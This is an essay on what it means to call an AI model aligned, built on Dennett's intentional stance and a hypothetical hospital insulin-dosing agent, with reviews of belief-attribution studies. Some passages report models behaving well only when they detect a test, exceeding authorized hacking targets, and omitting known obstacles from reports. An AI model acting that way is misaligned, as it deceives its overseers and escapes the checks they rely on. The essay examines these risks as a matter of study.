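# What it means to call an AI model aligned: pragmatist and stance-relative readings

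## What is being claimed when someone says a model is aligned?

AI developers now publish some version of the claim "this model is aligned" with nearly every major release. The claim means, roughly, that the model's goals or conduct match what the people responsible for it intend. OpenAI calls its model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch page. Anthropic prefers to state a level of risk. It judges that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with that model. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.2 the same rating in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the Fable 5.2 system card.

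Someone who calls a model aligned may be describing goals inside the model, describing a pattern in its behavior, or mainly telling people that they can go ahead and use it. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes it true that a person, a dog or a chess program wants something, and their answers apply to language models with surprisingly little adjustment.

A language model is a program with a very large number of numerical settings. Its developers adjust those settings until the program predicts text well, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can take actions such as sending a message or editing a file, look at the result, and take the next step. A behavioral test puts the model in a situation that someone has chosen and scores a record of what it does.

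Most of the public evidence behind the word "aligned" comes from tests of this kind. To test Astra, OpenAI gave models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and counted how often they went beyond their authorized target. Astra never did, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior.

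People can agree on a model's evaluation scores and still disagree about whether to call it aligned. OpenAI reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, did about as well as Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, took that as bad news because Astra had already seemed "pretty misaligned", and similar scores mean worse alignment if tests become more misleading as models improve. Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, identifies this pairing as one of the most important admissions in the model's system card. The two statements are compatible if the danger from a model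 depends on how much people hand over to it as well as on how it behaves. But then "aligned" and "safe to hand things over to" are different properties, and readers need to know which one a developer means.

### A hospital model with a clean record

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a language model as an agent. When a doctor orders insulin, the model reads the order and the patient's chart, then either releases the dose to the ward or holds the order for a person to review. Too much insulin can kill within hours. Holding back a dose the patient needs also does harm, usually more slowly.

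Before using the model with patients, the pharmacy tested it on 3,000 orders. Most were ordinary, but some contained planted errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or a dose meant for a different patient. The model released the sound orders and held the dangerous ones, so there were no bad releases, meaning releases of a dose that would have endangered the patient. These orders, and the way the pharmacy presented and scored them, make up the model's test regime, the finite set of situations and procedures in which anyone has observed its behavior.

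The hospital is now considering the model for two jobs.

1. The same work on the ward: releasing or holding insulin orders, with real patients at the other end.
2. Rewriting the dosing rules during a drug shortage. A supplier has failed, the fast-acting insulin is running out, and somebody has to decide which patients get what is left, what the others get in its place, how much and how often.

Nobody has tested the model on anything like the second job. It is a novel case, a situation that differs from the tests in a way that may change the model's behavior.

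The goal "release what is safe for the patient" would account for the clean record, and so would "release what a pharmacist would sign". Both fit all 3,000 results, because a pharmacist would sign for an ordinary dose, which is safe, and refuse a tenfold overdose, which isn't. The goals agree on these orders because pharmacists put the test together, and pharmacists train for years to sign what is safe and refuse what isn't. Testing another 30,000 orders of the same kind therefore wouldn't distinguish between the two goals.

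A model that aims at the patient's safety and one that aims at the pharmacist's signature act differently when a pharmacist would sign something unsafe. Suppose an insulin order is within every limit, but the patient's kidneys began to fail overnight. Failing kidneys clear insulin slowly, so a normal dose acts for too long. The lab result is in the chart, but on a page that a busy pharmacist seldom opens. The model that aims at safety holds the order, and the other releases it. An order like that could turn up on the ward, so the problem could arise in the first job too.

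In the second job the gap is much wider. Say the hospital still has plenty of regular insulin, an older kind that starts more slowly and lasts longer. A draft rule swaps it in unit for unit and leaves the timing of extra doses as it was, one every four hours if the patient's blood sugar stays high. The conversion is the standard one, the numbers look right, and a tired pharmacist signs. On the ward, though, the second dose arrives while the first is still working, and a patient's blood sugar can drop to a dangerous level. A model with the first goal has a reason to lengthen the interval even if that makes the rule more awkward for the nurses. A model with the second goal has no such reason, provided the draft gets its signature. (A good goal would not guarantee a good rule, of course. The model might aim at safety and know too little about insulin.)

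In the test, pharmacists checked orders against dosing rules that the model could not change. A model that rewrites those rules also changes which orders the pharmacists will sign later. If its goal is to get their signature, its own output now changes the standard it has to meet.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. Formal work on what tests can identify makes the point more general. The 3,000 results would also fit a third goal, "release what is safe whenever this looks like a test". Test orders might well look like tests, since their charts could be unusually complete and no impatient doctor would be phoning about them.

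Developers already have to take that third sort of hypothesis seriously. A model with the third goal would need evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize when it is being tested, and its behavior would have to depend on what it recognized. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) suggests calling this dependence evaluation sensitivity. The post also collects some of Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings tied the model's treatment of the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, 43% of transcripts scored that high, against 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, the figures don't show in which direction the awareness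 changes behavior, or by how much. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its tests reveal about behavior elsewhere. This doesn't show that the third hypothesis is true of any particular model, but it does mean that a clean record alone cannot rule it out.

### Three readings of the sentence

Now suppose that the company that sold the hospital its model says, "The model is aligned."

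On the inner-fact reading, the company is reporting a fact about the goals or values inside the model, whether or not anyone finds the report useful. The model's settings and the computation they produce determine whether it aims at patient safety, at signatures, or at something nobody has thought of. The 3,000 results are evidence about that fact, as a normal temperature is evidence against an infection, and the company's claim could be false even if every result is clean. Some of what developers write is easiest to read this way. A central claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with behavioral assessment, and also with its experience of earlier models and an examination of how it trained the current ones. Talk of unknown misalignment comes naturally to someone who thinks of misalignment as a condition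 inside the model that observers may have missed, though someone who thinks only of patterns in behavior that nobody has come across yet could also accept the claim.

On the stance-relative reading, the sentence "the model is aligned" is true when describing the model as an agent with acceptable goals predicts its behavior well. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To predict what the model will do with the next order, the head pharmacist looks at the chart and asks what somebody who cared about this patient would do. The prediction is right, as it would have been for all 3,000 orders in the test. If this method keeps working, no further, hidden fact is needed to make the sentence true. People can still be wrong about it, because they don't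 decide how well a description predicts. The sentence also doesn't specify the range of cases over which the description must predict well. "Cares about the patient" and "wants the signature" predict equally well over the test orders, but not over a range that includes the shortage.

On the license reading, the company permits its hearers to predict and rely on the model in stated ways, and makes itself answerable for that permission. This reading belongs to pragmatism, the philosophical tradition that explains a claim by what people may do once they accept it and what they must answer for when they make it. Nurses who hear "aligned" from the company may stop recalculating every dose that the model releases, and if a patient is harmed as a result, the company must answer to the hospital. The company needs to state how hearers may rely on the model, because permission to let it release orders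 is not permission to let it write the rules, and without stated limits hearers may rely on it for more than the company meant. OpenAI comes close to an explicit license on its launch page for Astra, where it tells users that they "can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It also attaches something like conditions, since it runs classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. Users are therefore invited to rely on the model together with its monitor.

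The readings can lead to different verdicts on the same model. Suppose the model the hospital bought actually has the signature goal. Someone who reads the company's sentence as a report of an inner fact will call it false, at least if patient safety is the only acceptable goal. Someone who reads it as stance-relative can call it true of the 3,000 orders and false of the shortage. On the license reading, the company may have been entitled to give permission for the ward, where signature and safety nearly always coincide, but not to extend that permission to the dosing rules.

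### Warrant and reliance

Whichever reading a person adopts, relying on a model means acting in a way that goes badly if the model does not behave as expected. A nurse who injects a dose because the model released it is relying on the model. A nurse who first recalculates the dose from the chart is relying on it much less. A researcher who only predicts what the model will do with the next order isn't relying on it at all, since nothing happens to anyone if the prediction is wrong. The stakes of relying on a model also vary. On the ward, a bad release puts one patient at risk, and a nurse with a glucose meter might catch it in time. A bad dosing rule reaches every patient on insulin, and the staff who follow it will think they are doing the right thing.

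Warrant is what entitles someone to believe something or rely on it. It is separate from truth. The model may in fact aim at patient safety even though the hospital, which has only the 3,000 results to go on, lacks warrant for handing it the dosing rules. Or the hospital may have excellent warrant for using the model on the ward and still lose a patient. Warrant also belongs to particular people. The engineer's warrant comes from running the test and reading the transcripts, while the warrant of a nurse who knows only that the company called the model aligned depends on how reliable the company's word is.

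A person can also have one kind of entitlement without the other. A hospital director might reasonably believe that the model would probably write sound shortage rules, yet lack warrant to put those rules into force until a pharmacist has checked them line by line. The director has the same 3,000 results as evidence for both jobs, and someone would still have to show that results that justify letting the model release orders also justify letting it rewrite the rules.

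## What does "aligned" mean if we follow Dennett's intentional stance?

On the stance-relative reading, whether "the model is aligned" is true depends on how well a certain kind of description predicts the model's behavior. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) explains what kind of description that is and why its success might be enough to make talk of goals true. The essay starts from two views of belief that people usually think are incompatible. On the first, whether somebody believes there is milk in the fridge is an internal fact about them, like whether they have caught a virus, and outsiders can only make more or less educated guesses about it. On the second, it is like whether they have style or talent, where an honest answer begins "well, that depends on what you're interested in". Dennett wanted to combine parts of both views, holding that belief is an objective matter but that an observer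 can identify it only by adopting a particular strategy for predicting behavior, and can confirm it only by checking how well the strategy works.

### Predicting a machine by asking what it wants

Dennett describes three such strategies, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance uses a thing's physical makeup, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics to predict what it will do. Chemists do this, and so does a cook who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. For the hospital's model, it would mean tracking the electrical state of billions of transistors while the model processes a single order. That would always work in principle, but nobody could do it.

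Someone who takes the design stance ignores a thing's physical details and assumes it will behave as designed. People can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method covers only designed behavior, so predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires physics. The pharmacy can use the design stance to predict that its model will read the chart before it answers, and that it will answer "release" or "hold", because the hospital's software accepts nothing else. But the pharmacy mostly wants to know which orders the model will hold, and nobody designed that directly. The developer adjusted the model's settings until the answers were good, and usually can't point to a component that catches tenfold overdoses.

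The intentional stance is useful for predicting what an AI model will do. The observer treats the model as a rational agent and works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that the model will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

Suppose an order comes in for 40 units of fast-acting insulin, for a patient whose earlier doses were all 4 units. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. The model has read the order and the chart, so the head pharmacist credits it with believing that the order is for 40 units and that the usual dose is 4. Its training included a great deal of medical text, so the pharmacist also credits it with believing that 40 units could kill this patient. Attributing a false belief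 would require a special explanation, such as that somebody typed another patient's weight into the chart. The pharmacist also supposes that the model wants patients to get the insulin they need safely. A rational agent with those beliefs and that desire would hold the order, so the pharmacist predicts that the model will hold it.

The pharmacist can't predict the wording of the note that the model will attach. Dennett makes a similar point about chess, where the intentional stance seldom identifies an opponent's next move but narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen that have some merit. The observer also starts by assuming rationality and revises that assumption downward when experience warrants it. If the model gets confused by charts that record weight in pounds, the pharmacist will predict confusion on those charts.

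Dennett's instruction to attribute the desires a system *ought* to have needs some care when the system is a model. For people, his list of basic desires (survival, food, comfort, absence of pain and so on) is uncontroversial, and he adds that evolution designed us to want more or less what we ought to want. With the model, the pharmacist assumed the good goal, "patient safety", because the hospital bought the model for that. Only a failed prediction would force the pharmacist to revise this assumption, and the 3,000 clean results contain none. If the pharmacist had started with "wants a signature", those results would have given just as little reason to change it.

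### Can't anything be interpreted as an agent?

Dennett's criterion for having beliefs and desires is generous. He holds that all it takes to be a true believer is to be a system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" with the intentional strategy. To believe something in particular is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

Dennett uses a lectern to raise the worry that the intentional stance could make anything count as a believer. Somebody could describe the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and it would stay put as predicted. But everybody already knew that it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so the description added no predictive power. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical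 way to predict what they will do.

A thermostat is harder to dismiss, since its behavior depends on the temperature. Dennett is willing to grant it half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, and holds that it differs from a person only in degree, though enormously. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* applies the worry to current AI, arguing that interpretivism, another name for interpretationism, ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

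Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a stricter test called the unity condition, which Dennett often seems to rely on without stating it. Talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of one chemical. A single link between stimulus and movement covers everything it does, so saying that it "wants food" adds nothing. Now suppose an animal runs, climbs, swims and digs for food, sometimes in response to smells and sometimes to sounds. Those episodes share only that each was a way to get food, so saying that the animal wants food does unify them.

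The hospital can apply this test to its model. If the model held every order above 30 units and released the rest, a numerical rule would describe its behavior, and the pharmacy wouldn't need to mention goals. In fact, the model held an order with a misplaced decimal point and also an order meant for a different patient, which might have looked ordinary on its own. Each held order would have endangered somebody, but a pharmacist would also have refused each one, and either description unites them equally well. The unity condition gives the hospital good reason to use the language of goals, but these cases don't settle which goal to attribute to the model.

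### When a pattern is really there

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) asks what makes a pattern in data real rather than only apparent. It begins with six frames of dots. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots, and in each row ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so that five black squares appear side by side. A program then added random noise, in a different amount for nearly every frame. The squares are obvious in the cleanest frame and still visible through a fair amount of speckle in others, but nobody can see them in the noisiest frame, although the same program produced it.

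According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a plain copy, whether or not anybody ever thinks of that description. Copying a frame dot by dot takes 900 binary digits. The cleanest frame can be described in far fewer, by giving the rule that the dots alternate in tens of black and white and then listing the few dots that break it. Naming one dot out of 900 takes ten binary digits, so this kind of description is shorter than the plain copy as long as there are fewer than about 90 exceptions. (More efficient codes can save digits even with more exceptions. If noise flips one dot in four, the best possible code needs about 730 digits on average.) In the noisiest frame, listing the exceptions takes as many digits as the plain copy, so the rule saves nothing.

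The same calculation applies to the hospital's test. The model's record is a string of 3,000 releases and holds, which takes 3,000 binary digits to copy. Suppose 150 of the orders contained planted errors. "The model releases everything" would then be a short description with 150 exceptions. Identifying one order out of 3,000 takes twelve digits, so listing the exceptions would take 1,800. "The model releases what is safe for the patient" has no exceptions. Anybody who has the charts and knows enough medicine can rebuild the record from that sentence, so it describes a real pattern.

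"The model releases what a pharmacist would sign" is about as short and has no exceptions either. "The model releases what is safe whenever an order looks like a test" is longer, and if every order in the test did look like a test, the extra words don't make it fit the results any better. So Dennett's measure gives the hospital a reason to prefer a shorter description of these 3,000 results, but no reason to think that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

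Two people can also find different patterns in the same data, and both patterns can be real. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, expects a lot of errors and sets the odds accordingly. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown's pattern is more accurate but takes much more work to apply. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones, who is getting just as rich as Brown by placing more bets, replies that an illusion wouldn't make anyone rich. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. Which pattern is worth using depends on how quickly people can spot it, how much calculation it takes, and how dangerous the errors are.

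The same can happen when two people interpret a person. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each have a scheme of Ella's beliefs and desires. The schemes mostly agree, and they occasionally fail in different places, with no pattern that would help either interpreter improve. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees. If Brown turns out to be right, Jones can still put his own failure down to noise. Dennett holds that this is no less principled than Brown doing the same after wrongly predicting Ella's order at a restaurant. Two schemes could be equally reliable over the long run and still disagree about a case this grave, and no deeper fact would make one of them the true account of Ella's beliefs and desires.

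### Mild realism and plain instrumentalism

Dennett calls the position in *Real Patterns* "mild realism". On this view, people can choose whether to take the intentional stance toward the model, but not whether the resulting predictions come true. Even when two schemes predict equally well, that is a fact someone can check. Beliefs and goals are therefore not simply up to the observer, though Ella's case can make it sound that way. A plain instrumentalist would accept that they are, because instrumentalists treat talk of goals as a useful way to make predictions, with nothing in the world for it to be right or wrong about.

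Dennett makes the point with Martians whose physics is so good that they can predict everything people do, particle by particle, without thinking of them as having beliefs. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they can predict each movement of the broker's fingers. But they would miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In the pharmacy, the model can hold an order by pressing a virtual button or by sending the pharmacist a message, however worded, and either way the dose doesn't reach the ward. An engineer who traced every voltage could predict each of these events and might never notice that they were all holds.

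Dennett compares his mild realism with several rival views. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behavior also exists, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. Someone who applied this view to AI would want to find the goal "patient safety" represented somewhere in the model before calling it aligned, which is a strong form of the inner-fact reading. Dennett objects that many small processes can together produce order in behavior with no clean copy of that order underneath. Richard Rorty held instead that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the people who see it. Dennett replies that astrology also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but no one has ever got rich by betting on them.

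Donald Davidson is closer to Dennett. He compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this understates the problem, because the choice of scale never changes a prediction about the weather, whereas Brown and Jones made different predictions about Ella. The hospital's two descriptions are like Brown's and Jones's because they lead to different predictions about the patient whose kidneys failed overnight.

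### The definition, and what a tie does to it

The stance-relative reading can now take a more exact form:

A model is aligned over a domain if, when we take the intentional stance, we best predict its behavior across that domain by attributing acceptable goals to it.

An intentional description describes a system in terms of its beliefs, its desires and the actions that would be rational given both. The domain is the range of situations the speaker has in mind, and the speaker has to state it. The definition leaves open whose standards make a goal acceptable, and patients, doctors and the hospital's lawyers might disagree. It also requires an intentional description that predicts the model's behavior well. If that behavior were so erratic that no set of goals helped anyone predict it, the model would be neither aligned nor misaligned.

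A domain can include situations that nobody has observed. The order for the patient with failing kidneys belongs to the domain of ward orders even if no such order has come in yet, and the model's behavior in that case is whatever it would do if one came in. So someone who adopts the stance-relative reading can be just as wrong about alignment as someone who believes in hidden inner goals, and the pharmacy still has to find out which pattern the model's behavior follows.

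If the domain is only the 3,000 test orders, though, "wants the patient safe" and "wants a signature" both fit perfectly, and no further evidence could separate them. The definition refers to *the* best description, so it doesn't settle a tie. The company could call the model aligned over that domain because a description with an acceptable goal does as well as any other. But by the same standard, somebody could say just as truly that the model only wants signatures. A more cautious standard would require every description that ties for best to attribute acceptable goals, and then the company couldn't call the model aligned even over its own test. The cautious standard suits the hospital better, since the lenient one would let the company say "aligned" without ruling out the goal that worries the hospital. Dennett would probably add that, over this domain alone, there is no fact about which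 of the two goals the model has.

Ties like this are easy to break. Bennett shows how with the example of an animal that snaps up flies and sometimes bits of bark blowing past in the wind. To tell whether it wants flies or just small dark things, we look at how it treats flies and bark on other occasions. If it hunts flies in several different ways and ignores bark that isn't blowing in the wind, it wants flies, and snapping at the bark was an error. The pharmacy could likewise look for orders that are signed but unsafe, such as the one for the patient with failing kidneys. If the model repeatedly holds such orders in varied circumstances, "wants a signature" begins to fail as a description.

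Bennett agreed with Dennett that there is some indeterminacy in the content of thoughts, and called Dennett's case for this "unanswerable". He accepted that when no evidence settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, there is no hidden fact about which it believes. Dennett had taken him to think that methods for interpreting behavior can always give thoughts a highly determinate content, which Bennett denied. His complaint was that Dennett made interpretation look like a matter of guesses and luck. Bennett thought observers could be a good deal more disciplined about which facts of behavior support which attribution.

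Dennett thought that radically different interpretations of a person are hardly ever equally well supported, because people do so much and in such varied circumstances. In a note to *True Believers*, he borrows a comparison from John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. The longer a coded message is, the smaller the chance that two unrelated decodings will both make sense of it. In this sense, a test of 3,000 similar orders is quite a short message, much shorter than the same model's behavior across every job that people give it.

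Ella's kind of tie could still survive. Suppose the pharmacy follows the model through 20,000 ward orders. "Wants the patient safe" mispredicts 300 of them, "wants a signature" mispredicts a different 300, and nobody can find a pattern in the misses. Suppose also that 5 of the misses for "wants the patient safe" were releases that put a patient in danger, that "wants a signature" predicted all 5, and that its own misses were all harmless. An engineer who counts every miss equally will still find a tie, but a hospital that weighs misses by the harm they do will call "wants a signature" the better predictor and conclude that the model is not aligned over the ward. Dennett allowed for this when he listed the danger of errors among the considerations in choosing a pattern. Whether the model counts as aligned then depends on what people need the predictions for, and once they have said what they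 need, anyone can check which description serves it better.

### Two recent versions

Philosophers who discuss language models have recently disagreed about whether success of this kind gives a system real beliefs and desires or only something like them. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend the first view, which they call "objective interpretationism", in their 2025 paper *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. In a comment on a post by the newsletter writer pauldfr, Goldstein explained the view by comparison with geology. Tectonic plates exist if the best geological theory includes them, which depends on whether they help explain what geologists observe. Psychologists observe behavior, so a system has beliefs and desires exactly when the best theory of its behavior includes them. Nobody calls tectonic plates merely "as if" objects, and Goldstein sees no reason to describe a model's beliefs and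 desires that way. On this view, a system can have them without having structured representations inside it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism requires only patterns in a system's behavior as a whole, not matching parts inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein, who argue for AI minds in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use a stricter standard and look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

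In reply to Goldstein, pauldfr wondered whether the comparison holds. Geologists infer that plates exist and cause earthquakes. It is less clear that someone who attributes a desire to a system, without positing anything inside it, has inferred a cause in the same way. An objective interpretationist can answer that attributing the desire is justified by what it explains. That answer will probably satisfy only people who already think a pattern in behavior can explain things.

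In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes the cautious option, which he calls quasi-interpretivism. A system has a "quasi-belief" if its behavior can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something with the belief, and quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretationists define belief by this same condition, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers as accepting the consequence that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it.

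Whether the model wants the patient safe or quasi-wants it makes no difference to predicting its next insulin order. Chalmers may still disagree with Goldstein and Lederman about simple machines. He requires only that a machine's behavior can be interpreted in terms of desires, while they ask whether desires belong to the *best* theory of that behavior. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the best theory might be the engineer's account of how it follows its map. The definition of "aligned" above follows Goldstein and Lederman in asking for the best description, but it doesn't need their claim that the goals in that description are real goals. Somebody who shares Chalmers's caution can read "goals" as "quasi-goals", and the definition works just as well.

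Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman do agree that the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires to the agent in a single conversation, or "thread" in Chalmers's term, and not to the model that runs in all of them. This changes what a developer can mean by "the model is aligned". If each of the 3,000 test orders was a separate conversation, then the test covered 3,000 agents making one decision each, and one decision is very little evidence of an agent's goals. The developer would be claiming that the agents that appear when people use this model nearly always have acceptable goals. A hospital would then want to know which conversations the company counted, and whether any of the agents that produced the clean record resembles the one that will draft the shortage rules.

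Congdon presses a related objection against Chalmers. If a user tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse, and to Congdon anything a single prompt can reverse looks more like a prediction about text than a psychological state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports the same problem in practice. It adopts the intentional stance as a working account of what a model believes, then warns that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than an animal's do, partly because models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behavior is enough for interpretation to work, even if it fails in some areas. If each conversation is a separate agent, the villain is another agent with different goals. That may answer the philosophical objection, but it doesn't help a developer who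 wants to call the model aligned over a domain in which some users will ask for the villain.

### Does interpretation put the goals there?

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, reject the idea that interpreting something could give it beliefs or desires. They take as an example the claim that the function of forest cover is to keep topsoil from washing away. Whether that claim is true depends on the ecology. Telling a fairy tale in which Father Erosion wants to carry off the soil and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him can't give the trees a function. Fodor and Lepore don't see how anyone "could make facts out of stances". By the same reasoning, a company couldn't give its model good goals by telling customers a story about a caring assistant.

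This objection applies to the view that taking the stance makes the attribution true, a view Dennett said in 1981 that he wanted to discourage. Under the definition above, the claim's truth depends on how well the description predicts, not on whether the company or anybody else chooses to use it.

Fodor and Lepore have another argument, harder to dismiss, that we can predict a system's behavior without assuming it is rational. Dennett had argued that unless we assume a system believes what follows from its other beliefs, we can't rule out that it will do something utterly stupid, and so can't predict anything. Fodor and Lepore answer that attributions would still be useful if people drew the obvious conclusion only 87 percent of the time, and that we often predict people's mistakes. Someone who regularly plays chess against a person who reliably falls for knight forks (a knight's attack on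 two pieces at once) can count on the next one working without knowing what goes wrong in that person's planning.

Dennett does allow observers to start from perfect rationality and revise downward. Fodor and Lepore object that this doesn't explain how anyone can predict irrational behavior unless there are regularities linking mental states to one another and to behavior. If there are, observers could use those regularities to make predictions without assuming rationality. For the hospital, the example also shows that an aligned model can make dangerous mistakes. The best description of a model might be "wants the patient safe and reliably overlooks lab results on the third page of the chart". Its goal is acceptable, so it counts as aligned under the definition, but it will still release the dose for the patient whose kidneys are failing.

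Their last example is a newsboy. They can predict that tomorrow's paper will arrive because the newsboy intends to deliver it and people reliably do what they intend. They have never asked about his motives, and if they did, they would infer from the reliable deliveries some set of desires that made delivering the paper sensible. The head pharmacist may be in the same position. After 3,000 clean results, anyone would expect the model to hold the next tenfold overdose, and the pharmacist may add "it wants the patient safe" afterward to make sense of an expectation already based on the record. In that case, the successful predictions are no evidence for that goal over any other, and only an experiment can show whether attributing goals to a model predicts its behavior better than expecting more of the same.

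## Does attributing beliefs and goals predict what language models do?

To find out whether the head pharmacist's talk of goals adds anything to the model's record, we can make the two kinds of description compete. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to do this with probabilities. A "device" description says how a system responds to each input. An "agent" description names something the system is trying to bring about and assumes that it mostly takes the best available step toward it. The observer works out how probable the behavior would be under each kind of description, gives the two kinds equal odds at the start, and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence:

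P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" compares two descriptions of a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Under the device description, the triangle reacts only to whatever is directly in front of it and to its own last move, while under the agent description it wants one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favored the agent description by about 900 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent. One that headed for a balloon and then turned toward another was classified as an agent only if agents could occasionally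 switch goals.

The result depends on which descriptions the observer compares. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but the only goals it included were the four balloons, so "wants to avoid walls" was never considered. The method also can't distinguish between the hospital's two candidate goals, since both make the test results equally probable. It can only help with the earlier question of whether to talk about goals at all.

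### Sixteen questions about one patient

The triangle's device description needed a table with just 24 entries. Nobody could write such a table for a language model, so Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked the narrower question of whether a model acts as if it has a belief about some yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. If it does, a single number, its degree of belief, should account for all its answers that depend on that fact. An observer who works out the number from some of those answers should be able to predict the rest.

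Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions about each patient to each model. One asked for the probability of kidney disease, and two asked for rougher versions of it (a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges). The other 13 asked for decisions. One was simply whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 put the same choice in three different ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
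- Accept or decline a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.
- Screen or don't screen, given that missing a sick patient costs nine times as much as screening a healthy one.

The best average result comes from saying yes to all three when the chance of disease is above 10%, and no to all three when it is below. Smolin and Wilder also used matching sets for 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

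They ran the experiment in two other domains, with 500 cases in each. In one, the model read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the other, it forecast the results of social science experiments. The nine models ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Terra.

A single number could predict 16 answers for an uninteresting reason. With enough decimal places, 0.7310466 could be a code for "screen, decline the bet, screen" and so on, and then it would have nothing to do with belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that the chance of a "yes" only ever rise as the number rises. For the yes-or-no decisions they used the formula

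log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of the belief, with b greater than zero

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a and b are fitted separately for each question. They also fixed the scale, so that the probability the model states equals the number on average. With those constraints, a higher number has to mean that the model acts more as if the patient is ill.

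They fitted the formulas on about four fifths of the cases and made predictions for the rest. For each new patient, they inferred the number from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the strongest models, concordance (the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order) was between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing would get 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers (R-squared). Predictions from the inferred belief were therefore a good deal better than always guessing the average answer to each question, which is close to what the pharmacist would do by expecting more of the same.

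Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number per case could predict answers to kinds of question the observer had never seen. They fitted the formulas on two ways of presenting the choice and predicted answers to the third, fitted them on two domains and predicted the third, or did both at once. They adjusted the formula for the threshold implied by each instruction but did not refit it for the new setting. For the most capable models, the predictions still ordered the cases almost perfectly, and R-squared was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Using two numbers per case or a more flexible curve made no detectable improvement.

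Weaker models did much worse. They became more likely to say yes as the inferred probability rose, but the relationship was loose. Their effective threshold also depended on how the question was put, and many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to order a screening at the same odds. An observer therefore couldn't predict such a model's bets from its screening decisions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models can have something like a degree of belief. But the models lack a step in which they state it as a probability and compare it with the instructed threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra came much closer to doing that.

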